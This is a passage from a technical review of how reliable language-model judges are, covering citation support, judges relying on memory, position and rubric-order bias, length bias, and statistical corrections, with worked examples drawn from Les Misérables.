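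On biomedical questions, 81.8 per cent of the citations went to the first two of five documents. If models do the same with passages from a novel in their original order, their answers will quote too much from the early chapters.

Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen larger and newer models, which answered 222 questions from four sets of medical guidelines and gave a quotation for every claim. A program checked whether each quotation was genuine, and a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then decided whether it supported every part of the claim. If the quotation supported only part, the judge searched the sections the answering model had read for the missing evidence. All figures are shares of the answering model's claims.

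| Model | Genuine quotation | Full support | Full support after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted, but most of its quotations left out part of the claim they were meant to support. For instance, it advised that a pregnant woman should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without giving the week. The evidence was usually available (last column). Opus wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and these were harder to support, but it also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

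Literary answers are prone to the same fault. Suppose an answer says "The bishop buys Valjean's soul and binds him to become an honest man" and quotes "It is your soul that I buy from you" as evidence. The quotation supports only the first of the two claims. Adding the bishop's reminder, a few lines earlier, that Valjean promised to become an honest man would help support the second, although a careful answer would also mention that Valjean can't remember making any promise.

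The judge in the medical study agreed with two of the researchers about as closely as they agreed with each other. Each researcher labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge's kappa was 0.86 with one and 0.81 with the other, and the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.85. But the judge was given only the question, the claim and the quotation. That is enough for most guidelines, where a sentence usually means what it appears to mean. A judge given only the same three things for a question about *Les Misérables* would accept the bishop's lie that he gave Valjean the candlesticks.

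### Does the judge use the text it receives?

Giving the judge the source should help it assess context, if it reads the source carefully. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Context Matter?* with ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries with their source texts. The judge first has to decide whether refusing to answer was justified. If both responses give an answer, it should prefer the one that keeps to the source. If they tie, it should prefer the more complete one, and then the more concise one.

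A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders, which guessing would achieve 25 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1 did best of 20 models, with 55.3 per cent. Its accuracy on single verdicts was higher, because a judge that picks a different answer after the swap is right once. That accuracy was at most about 78 per cent (55.3 + 44.7/2), which assumes o1 was never wrong in both orders.

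The overall figure covers widely varying results. When choosing which response kept to the source, o1 scored 84.4 per cent for answers to questions and 59.2 per cent for summaries. MiniCheck, a small model built to detect unsupported statements, scored 83.2 and 70.4 per cent. A small specialised model can therefore check support as well as a general model or better.

On conciseness in answers to questions, o1 scored 15.3 per cent, worse than guessing. Some of the losing answers in this group were copies of the winners with irrelevant quotations added. But the losing answers averaged 281 tokens and the winning ones 116, so o1 may have favoured the losing answers for their length rather than their quotations.

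In GPT-4o's review of explanations from six judges, many correct verdicts rested on the wrong criterion. Leaving out those verdicts lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. Accuracy also tended to fall as the source and the answers got longer. The longest sources had just under 10,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the length of *Les Misérables*.

A judge may also rely on its memory rather than the text. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in four sets of factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the answers provided. Half the responses matched the wrong answers and half the correct ones. A judge that followed the provided answers would score 100 per cent, one that followed its memory would score 0, and one that rejected every response would score 50.

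On school science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0 to 36.2 per cent, but GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent. Reasoning seems to help, since accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent for the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B but only to 85.2 per cent for the version that reasons before answering. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's memory, which is good evidence that conflict between the two caused the errors.

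These references were single names or terms, and a judge might rely more on a whole chapter. With novels, the most likely conflicts are between a famous book and its adaptations. In the 2012 film of *Les Misérables*, Fantine and the bishop both appear to Valjean as he dies, so a model that has learned the film's plot has some reason to doubt that Fantine and the bishop never meet. The film can't fully explain Gemini's verdict, which cited a different scene. Such conflicts are less likely with an obscure novel, because the judge has learned little about it.

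Memory can also make a judge look better at checking evidence than it is. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave fact-checking judges evidence that belonged to other claims, so they should usually have declined to decide. A judge with 9 billion parameters still ruled on 43 of 300 claims, and 27 of those rulings matched the reference label. A judge with 27 billion parameters ruled on 21, of which 17 matched. The judges may have already known these answers. A judge of literary answers could likewise approve a quotation because it knows the claim is true, even if the quotation doesn't support it. Replacing the quotation with an irrelevant one would reveal this.

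### Ruling against its own evidence

A judge that lists the relevant evidence before it decides may not follow its own list. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four judges 150 factual claims with evidence on both sides. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. Xu instructed the judges to answer "conflicting" in such cases and gave them three worked examples.

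The table shows how often the judges ruled for one side anyway, first with the ordinary prompt and then when they had to list the evidence for and against. The last column counts the times a judge that had to list the evidence ruled for one side even though its own list included evidence for the other.

| Judge | One-sided rulings | One-sided rulings after listing | Opposing evidence on the list |
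|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 |

Listing the evidence helped three of the four judges. But in two thirds of the remaining one-sided rulings, GPT-5.6 Terra had listed evidence for the other side and still ruled against that side.

Critics often legitimately record a counterargument and reject it. Doing so was an error here because the instructions reserved a separate verdict for mixed evidence, though whether the evidence was mixed depends on the dataset's labels, which Xu did not have people recheck. The result still matters for literary judging because accurate quotations don't prove that the judge weighed them. If the judge quotes a passage that contradicts its verdict, a person should look at the case.

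### Letting an opponent check the quotation

Debate is another way to test whether a quotation is used in context and supports the claim. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a short story, often science fiction. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text, so the judge could trust that it was genuine. If one debater quoted something out of context, the other could quote the lines around it.

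When judges read a debate but not the story, models chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time and humans 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without the debate. The judges therefore learned a good deal about the story from quotations that an opponent could challenge.

In the Fantine comparison, an opponent could have quoted the notice of the bishop's death. Each question in the debates had one correct answer, but a dispute about what the silver means would be harder to settle with quotations, because both debaters could quote accurately and in context.

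## How much does the order of the answers matter?

The order of the answers can decide a close comparison. In one test on summaries of stories, GPT-4o preferred one system's summaries 62 per cent of the time when they came first and 26 per cent of the time when they came second. Some newer judges are much less affected by order, but a judge that is nearly neutral on one task can be badly biased on another. Several judges favour the second answer. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the order bias, but it doesn't make the individual verdicts reliable.

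### Three measures of position bias

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined position bias in more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judge models. It is unrelated to the 2026 paper on length controls mentioned earlier, which has the same main title. The judges, released in 2023 and 2024, compared answers from about 40 systems on 22 tasks, eight from MT-Bench and the rest from DevBench, a collection of software development problems.

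Shi and colleagues used three measures:

- Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it receives the same prompt several times. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same winner after an order swap.
- Preference fairness measures which position gains from the inconsistent verdicts. It runs from −1, if the first-shown answer always wins, to +1, if the second-shown answer always wins. A score of 0 means that neither position gains overall.

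The published formula for preference fairness multiplies several counts and rates and then rescales the result. For two answers, it simplifies to

preference fairness = (pairs where the second-shown answer wins both times − pairs where the first-shown answer wins both times) / all pairs.

Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 questions about *Les Misérables*, in both orders, with these results:

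| Outcome over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X wins both times | 40 |
| Y wins both times | 20 |
| The first-shown answer wins both times | 30 |
| The second-shown answer wins both times | 10 |

Position consistency is 60 per cent, and preference fairness is (10 − 30)/100 = −0.2. If X's answer always comes first, X wins 40 + 30 = 70 per cent of the comparisons. If it always comes second, X wins 40 + 10 = 50 per cent. Two experimenters with the same judge and the same answers, each using only one of these orders, would therefore report different results, one a clear victory for X and the other a draw. X's average win rate over both orders is 60 per cent.

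The table shows results for six of the judges.

| Judge | Repetition stability, MT-Bench | Position consistency, MT-Bench | Position consistency, DevBench | Preference fairness, MT-Bench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 82% | 83% | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 76% | 80% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 82% | 76% | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 57% | 23% | +0.18 | +0.75 |
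| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 62% | 84% | +0.23 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 80% | 89% | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Most of these judges almost always gave the same verdict when they saw the same prompt again, so chance can't explain why they changed it in roughly a fifth of pairs or more when the answers switched places. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on chat answers but tended to prefer the second answer on software problems.

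Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judge in the DeepMind study of novels, picked a different winner in 38 per cent of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers were swapped, and it tended to favour the second answer. Bohnet and colleagues randomized the order in the DeepMind study, so a bias like this shouldn't have consistently favoured one system, but it would have made individual verdicts less reliable.

### Order matters most in close contests

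Shi and colleagues found that judges were most consistent when one system was much better than the other. They measured this quality gap as the distance between a system's win rate and 50 per cent, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win. In the example above, X's win rate is 60 per cent, so the gap is 10 points.

Part of this relationship comes from the way the gap is measured. Every inconsistent pair moves the win rate towards 50 per cent, so a judge that is consistent on 60 per cent of pairs can't produce a win rate more than 30 points from 50 per cent, however good one system is. The conclusion is still plausible, because a slight bias towards one position can only change a verdict that was already close. A better test would measure quality independently, for instance with marks from human readers.

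The lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt had little or no effect on position bias. Longer answers were associated with slightly different preference fairness, but not with lower consistency. But the prompts were for ordinary chat and software tasks, so the result doesn't show what happens when the judge also has to read a whole novel.

The quality gap is a bigger concern for literature. Two competent readings of the bishop's gift may be close in quality, and order is most likely to affect the result when answers are close. Many benchmark pairs are easier. At least 12 of the 15 judges agreed on more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, so a judge's average consistency there probably overstates how consistent it would be when comparing two good essays.

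### Which position gains?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested favoured the first answer, but we can no longer assume that judges do. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Zhang, Meng and colleagues had three models compare 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders, with ties allowed and randomness in the models' output set to the minimum. The table shows how many of each judge's verdicts changed when the order was swapped.

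| Judge | Verdict changed | First-shown answer won both times | Second-shown answer won both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 |

In the remaining changed verdicts, the judge declared a tie in only one of the two orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the summary shown second in almost four fifths of all pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little preference for either position.

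*BayesJudge* is a statistical method for separating such a lean from the quality of the answers. It extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving each pair a quality difference θ and each judge a position bias β. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge prefers a given answer (the logarithm of the chance that it wins divided by the chance that it loses) are

2θ + 2β when the answer comes first, and

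2θ − 2β when it comes second.

Adding the two lines cancels β and leaves the quality difference, and subtracting them leaves the bias. With only one order, it is impossible to tell whether an answer was chosen for its quality or its position. The estimates of β were −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These values imply that the judges would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 99, 76 and 55 per cent of the time, respectively. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is compatible with no bias.

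Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better on chat answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing each pair of answers in both orders, and measured how far the share of verdicts for the first-shown answer was from 50 per cent. In the example with X and Y, the first-shown answer wins 120 of 200 verdicts, or 60 per cent, which is 10 points away.

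| Judge | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points |

The equivalent figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the news summaries would be about 40 points. The two studies used different prompts and tasks, and 16 summaries of the same article may be closer in quality than 16 answers to a chat question. Still, a researcher who chose this model for its MT-Bench result would have been badly misled about how it behaves on summaries, and the same could happen with answers about novels.

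The distance from 50 per cent can also be small when many verdicts are unstable. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first in 20 pairs out of 100 and whichever comes second in another 20, the distance is zero, although order decided 40 of the pairs. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal the effect of order either. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had the largest biases of the 21 judges, yet when Norman and colleagues reran the test, both scored at least 0.95 on a measure of agreement between runs.

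The evidence on GPT-4o-mini is contradictory. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had it compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. Answer A won most of the verdicts on 21 questions (72 per cent), which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first answer. GPT-4.1-mini preferred A on 17 of the 29, which could easily be chance.

However, GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, and the larger GPT-4o had written all the B answers. If the order was random in every trial, as the paper describes, A can't simply mean the first-shown answer. If it did, a judge with a real preference between the answers would have split its verdicts about evenly between A and B, but on the typical question only 4 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from the majority. The 72 per cent may therefore reflect a preference for GPT-4o-mini's own answers, and Yagubyan acknowledges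 that self-preference could explain part of it.

### Summaries of stories in both orders

The evidence closest to literature comes from *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025), which compares ordinary retrieval with two versions of GraphRAG, the system that Edge and colleagues introduced. The local version retrieves characters and other entities, the relations between them and detailed summaries, while the global version retrieves only broad summaries. One test used collections of stories, with queries mostly about particular characters or events. GPT-4o and, in a later version of the paper, GPT-5.4 judged which system's summary was more comprehensive and which was more diverse, meaning that it gave a broader view.

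The table gives GraphRAG's win rate against ordinary retrieval on the stories.

| GraphRAG version and criterion | Judge | GraphRAG first | GraphRAG second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 62% | 26% | 44% |
| Local, comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 47% | 23% | 35% |
| Local, diversity | GPT-4o | 63% | 55% | 59% |
| Local, diversity | GPT-5.4 | 56% | 44% | 50% |
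| Global, comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 26% | 6% | 16% |
| Global, comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Global, diversity | GPT-4o | 85% | 74% | 79% |
| Global, diversity | GPT-5.4 | 61% | 47% | 54% |

In all eight comparisons, GraphRAG did better when its summary came first. In three of them, swapping the order changed which system won more than half the time. The paper's main text and appendix label the two orders in opposite ways, so the size of these shifts is more certain than their direction. According to the appendix, though, GPT-4o often favoured the first summary.

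Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 reduces position bias without eliminating it. On the stories, this is true only for comprehensiveness, where the shifts fell from 36 and 20 points to 24 and 9. For diversity, they grew slightly, from 8 and 11 points to 12 and 14. The improvement was larger on transcripts of meetings, where moving local GraphRAG's summary from first to second place lowered its win rate for comprehensiveness from 97 to 12 per cent with GPT-4o and from 44 to 12 per cent with GPT-5.4.

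Both judges found ordinary retrieval more comprehensive than global GraphRAG, whichever summary came first. The order shifted GPT-4o's verdict less in that lopsided comparison (20 points) than in the closer one with local GraphRAG (36 points). Putting the win rates into the *BayesJudge* formula gives nearly the same strength of bias in both cases, about 0.43 and 0.38. This calculation is rough because the formula describes single pairs, but it shows how the same bias can have a larger effect when two systems are closely matched.

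The choice of judge sometimes mattered more than the order. Global GraphRAG's average win rate for diversity was 79 per cent with GPT-4o and 54 per cent with GPT-5.4. Swapping the order of the answers can't show which judge is right.

For long explanatory answers, Jahan and colleagues report much smaller effects. Swapping the answers raised GPT-4o's agreement with human preferences by 0.5 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 2.0 points and Llama 4 Scout's by 1.7. However, agreement can stay the same even if a judge always chooses the first answer, which was also true of the label swap in the whole-novel study.

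### What the remedies cost

Three remedies are common, and the example of X and Y shows how they differ.

| Remedy | Calls for 100 pairs | Result for X | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each pair once, in random order | 100 | About 60%, give or take 3 points | No record of which verdicts depended on order |
| Judge both orders and average | 200 | 60% | Random errors, and a win rate closer to 50% |
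| Judge both orders and call inconsistent pairs ties | 200 | 40 wins, 20 losses, 40 ties | Real ties mixed with verdicts that order decided |

Random order stops the bias from favouring one system, but the result still depends partly on chance. In 40 of the 100 pairs, the order alone determines whether X wins, which is like tossing a coin 40 times. The number of wins for X therefore varies from one random draw to another, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.25), or about 3 wins.

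Averaging over both orders removes this variation but doubles the cost, and the money may be better spent on more questions. If the 100 pairs are typical, judging them in both orders gives a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 for judging 200 different pairs once each in random order. The larger set also needs twice as many answers from the systems. With a judge as biased as Claude Haiku 4.5 was on news summaries, judging in both orders would be much better, because its two verdicts on a pair usually favour different answers and cancel out.

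Even after averaging over both orders, a strong position bias hides real differences between systems. Suppose another judge picks whichever answer is shown second in 80 pairs out of 100, and picks X both times in the other 20. X's average is 60 per cent, the same as before, although X won every pair in which the judge chose consistently. Publishing the position consistency next to the win rate would let readers tell the two judges apart.

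Treating inconsistent pairs as ties gives X the same 60 per cent if each tie counts as half a win, and 67 per cent if the experimenter discards the ties. The advantage of this rule is that a person can review the 40 disputed pairs, which may include answers of equal quality, pairs in which position bias outweighed a difference in quality, and random mistakes.

Letting the judge declare a tie helps to separate real ties from clear wins. Zhang and colleagues prove in *BayesJudge* that the number of real ties can't be worked out from forced choices. An even split over 100 pairs could mean 50 clear wins for each side, or 100 ties decided by guessing. The gain may be small in practice, since the models that Tripathi and colleagues tested rarely declared ties in direct comparisons.

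None of these remedies deals with a judge that gives different verdicts on identical input. In Yagubyan's test, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair, although the random order of the answers may have caused some of this. On average, it took a vote over 11 trials to match the majority of all 50 trials 95 per cent of the time. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 trials were not enough to meet that standard. Reducing the randomness in the models' output lowered the share of verdicts that differed from the majority to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini.

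Repeated trials need to cover both orders, because a majority vote in a single order only makes the bias more consistent. For a judge that reads all of *Les Misérables*, 11 trials in each order would take about 16 million tokens to compare two answers. It makes more sense to repeat trials only for pairs whose verdict changes after the first swap.

Asking judges for a verdict without having them write out their reasoning first may also help. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cases of extreme position bias when judges answered this way. The usual advice is to ask for reasons before the verdict, so an experimenter who skips them should check that accuracy doesn't suffer.

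### The order of options in a rubric

Pointwise scoring avoids the problem of answer order, but a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5 is also a list, and judges can favour the score in a particular position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on chat answers, news summaries and 96 stories by human writers. The judges scored each text ten times, with the score descriptions in a different order each time, so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge without position bias would pick the score in each position 20 per cent of the time.

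On the stories, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option 29.3 per cent of the time and the first 13.9 per cent. The smaller of two gpt-oss models favoured the first option, picking it 26.4 per cent of the time and the last 18.9 per cent, while the larger one showed no significant bias. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence, empathy and surprise, the order of those criteria also affected the scores.

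These shifts can change which answer wins. Reordering the rubric produced a different winner for 15 to 41 per cent of prompts with several competing answers. Averaging scores over different orders brought them closer to human ratings mainly for the judges with a strong bias. For two of these judges, the correlation with human ratings of the stories rose by nearly 0.08.

Xu and colleagues found that random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Where averaging scores across orders helped, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85 per cent. Using three to five random orders would therefore be a reasonable precaution for a rubric on literary answers, though it means running the judge three to five times instead of once.

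## Do judges favour longer answers?

Most judge models favour longer answers somewhat more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers to general requests in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9 per cent of pairs and the annotators in 60.2 per cent. Only the gap of almost five points counts as length bias, because a longer answer is often better. The bias varies widely between judges, and a few prefer shorter answers. None of these measurements comes from answers about literature, where a quotation makes an answer both longer and better supported.

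### More content or more words?

A longer answer may contain more evidence or only repeat itself. The controlled test with the bishop's line would distinguish these cases by comparing a relevant quotation with a restatement of the same length. Hou and colleagues adjusted for length statistically in their study of citations.

Large differences in length matter most. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer one on overall quality 9.1 points more often than the annotators did. When the lengths differed by less than a quarter, there was no gap. As Mikhailov and colleagues point out, length and content vary together in these pairs, so the judges may sometimes have credited content that the annotator overlooked.

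Padding an answer on purpose gives a cleaner test. In the 50 padded pairs from *Judging the Judges* (2026), the padded answer was about 2.8 times as long as the original. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the padded answer than the original.

| Judge | Padded answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points |
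| GPT-4o | −4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points |

All five judges preferred a complete answer to a shortened copy of it in 88 to 100 per cent of cases, so they could detect missing content. Claude's preference for the shorter answer is only six pairs out of 50 and may be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges may also have favoured its style.

An experimenter who already has human verdicts can measure length bias without writing new answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which tests judges of answers about images, uses this formula:

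length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

If a judge agreed with literary readers on 80 per cent of the pairs where the readers preferred the longer answer and 60 per cent of those where they preferred the shorter one, its length bias would be 20 percentage points. The literature students' verdicts in *LitSeg* would suit this test.

Jahan and colleagues compared judges with people on long explanatory answers, and counted how often the judges chose the longer answer when the two disagreed. GPT-4o did so in 248 of 419 disagreements and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 248 of 432. Llama 4 Scout was closer to even, with 232 of 431.

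Separately, long answers may be harder to judge accurately. On three of the six datasets in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), four recent judges generally became less accurate as answers got longer, but on another dataset their accuracy stayed level or rose.

### A system that beat itself

The most striking demonstration of length bias comes from *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which examined GraphRAG and two similar systems, LightRAG and FastGraphRAG. It used three collections of text from university textbooks, one on agriculture, one on music and one on mixed subjects. GPT-4o-mini wrote every system's answers and also judged them.

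The first test compared LightRAG with itself. Two runs of the same system should win equally often, but the answers shown first had a win rate over 30 percentage points higher than those shown second.

To measure length bias, they again compared two runs of LightRAG, this time cancelling out the effect of order. The answers averaged about 200 tokens. When one was 25 tokens longer than the other, roughly the length of a sentence or of a line from Hugo with a few words to introduce it, the gap between their win rates exceeded 50 percentage points. Without ties, that means more than 75 per cent against less than 25.

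The two answers had similar core content, but the extra sentence could have made a useful point, so some of this gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Zeng and colleagues also say, without giving figures, that even meaningless extra tokens may improve an answer's chances.

The third problem, which they call trial bias, is that repeating the evaluation can change the result. They compared ordinary retrieval with FastGraphRAG, which ranks the material it finds, five times on the same agriculture questions. FastGraphRAG won two trials, ordinary retrieval won two, and one was a tie, so a single trial could have produced any of the three results.

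The biases can also add up. In another comparison of LightRAG with itself, one set of answers was longer and always came first, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 90 per cent of the wins. Four other judges, including Gemini Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, also preferred that set.

### How LightRAG lost its lead

Under the usual method, LightRAG beat ordinary retrieval by 72 per cent to 28. Its answers were usually longer, and the judge always saw them first. Zeng and colleagues then repeated the comparison with controls for all three biases:

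1. Both systems answer freely, and the one with the shorter answer tries again with the longer answer's length as its target.
2. The judge scores both answers from 0 to 5 on comprehensiveness, relevance, empowerment and directness. It does this twice in each order, and the answer with the higher average total wins.
3. The experimenter repeats the whole evaluation 25 times and reports the median and the spread.

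With these controls, ordinary retrieval performed slightly better. The table compares LightRAG's win rates on the agriculture collection with those its developers published.

| LightRAG's opponent | Published win rate | Win rate with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 66.7% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 56.4% | 32.3% |

Part of the drop comes from Zeng and colleagues allowing ties, which the original method didn't. In most comparisons, they recorded ties in more than 20 per cent of cases. If exactly 20 per cent of the cases in the comparison with ordinary retrieval were ties, LightRAG won 49 per cent (39.1/80) of the rest. It would still have lost its lead, but the drop would be about 18 points instead of 28.

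The questions changed as well. The earlier method generated them from the beginnings and ends of documents. When Zeng and colleagues tried it on the first Harry Potter novel, it produced a question about predicting box-office success. Their own method picks characters, relations or larger groups of connected entities and gives the question writer the passages about them. Forty people who knew the story rated how well the book could answer each question, and the average was 4.40 out of 5 for the new method, compared with 2.92 for the earlier one. The new method is useful for generating questions about novels, but changing the questions makes the cause of LightRAG's fall less certain. Zeng and colleagues would have needed to add the controls one at a time to find out how much of the fall was due to length.

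### Rewriting answers to the same length

Length alignment, the first of the three controls, has a serious weakness because the judge no longer reads the answer the system originally gave. The system that wrote less has to write more, even if the question needed only a short answer. If the lengths still differ by more than ten words after several attempts, a language model pads the shorter answer without changing its meaning. A judge that dislikes padding, as Claude Sonnet 4 may, would then mark the answer down for something the experimenter did.

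The procedure brings 85 per cent of pairs within the limit, and Zeng and colleagues discard the rest. The discarded pairs may not be typical, since a system that has found little material will struggle to write more.

Aligning the lengths of literary answers could also erase the difference under study. Suppose one answer quotes the bishop and the other doesn't. If the second is lengthened by a sentence, that sentence might contain a quotation too, and the experimenter could no longer test whether the judge rewards quotations.

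The full procedure also takes as many as 15,000 calls to the judge for each pair of systems, because it uses 150 questions, two orders, two repetitions and up to 25 rounds.

### Setting the effect of length to zero

Statistical control leaves the answers unchanged and corrects the win rate for length afterwards. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline for comparison. Against its own standard answers, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9 per cent of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when told to give as much detail as possible.

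Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the log-odds that system m beats baseline b on question x are

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The first term is the general difference in strength between the two systems, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the second term, d is how much longer the system's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The program estimates φ separately for each system. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The third term allows for questions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

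The length correction sets the length term in the fitted regression to zero, calculates the probability of a win on each question and averages the results. For the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo, this narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3 per cent to 41.9–51.6 per cent.

Suppose a system's answers about *Les Misérables* are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its advantage in strength is 0.2, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, and the question term is zero. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the log-odds are 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.81, which gives a win rate of 69 per cent. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2 and the win rate is 55 per cent, so the correction lowers the win rate by 14 points. That is fair if the extra length is repetition, but if it consists of well-chosen quotations, the system loses credit it deserved. The regression can't distinguish these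 cases because length is the only property of the answers it includes.

Correcting for length seems to help on everyday requests. It raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 systems, however, the improvement could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The method also needs both long and short answers from each system, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a system's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the regression has little data for separating the effect of length from the effect of the system's quality.

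A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the short length of the answers, and the win rate rose from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2 per cent.

For literary answers, an experimenter could add a term for the number of quotations to the same regression and set only the length term to zero. This would separate the effect of length from the effect of quotations if the data included long answers without quotations and short answers with them.

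### Is it length or information?

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that judges prefer long answers mainly because those answers contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and other qualities that don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They estimate it with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much information the answer adds beyond what the question already determines.

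In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote or altered answers in several ways, then judged them against its ordinary answers, to separate the effect of length from that of information. Answers pasted three times in a row gained length but no information, and won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. When GPT-4 aimed for relevant detail, its answers had more information and won 65.8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 16.0 per cent when it aimed for brevity.

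GPT-4 therefore didn't reward every kind of added length. This seems to conflict with the effect of meaningless tokens that Zeng and colleagues observed with GPT-4o-mini, but a judge might miss an empty sentence and still detect that the same answer appears three times.

Beyond a certain point, extra length also stopped helping. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval questions at five different lengths. The baseline was its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

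| Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 words | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 words | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 words | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 words | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The longest answers had the most information by the entropy measure but won less often than those of about 700 words. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the longest answers being less desirable, for example because they were inconsistent. The sharp fall in the length-controlled figure is harder to explain by quality. Nearly all of these answers must have been much longer than the baseline's, so the regression may have had too little variation in length to estimate its effect.

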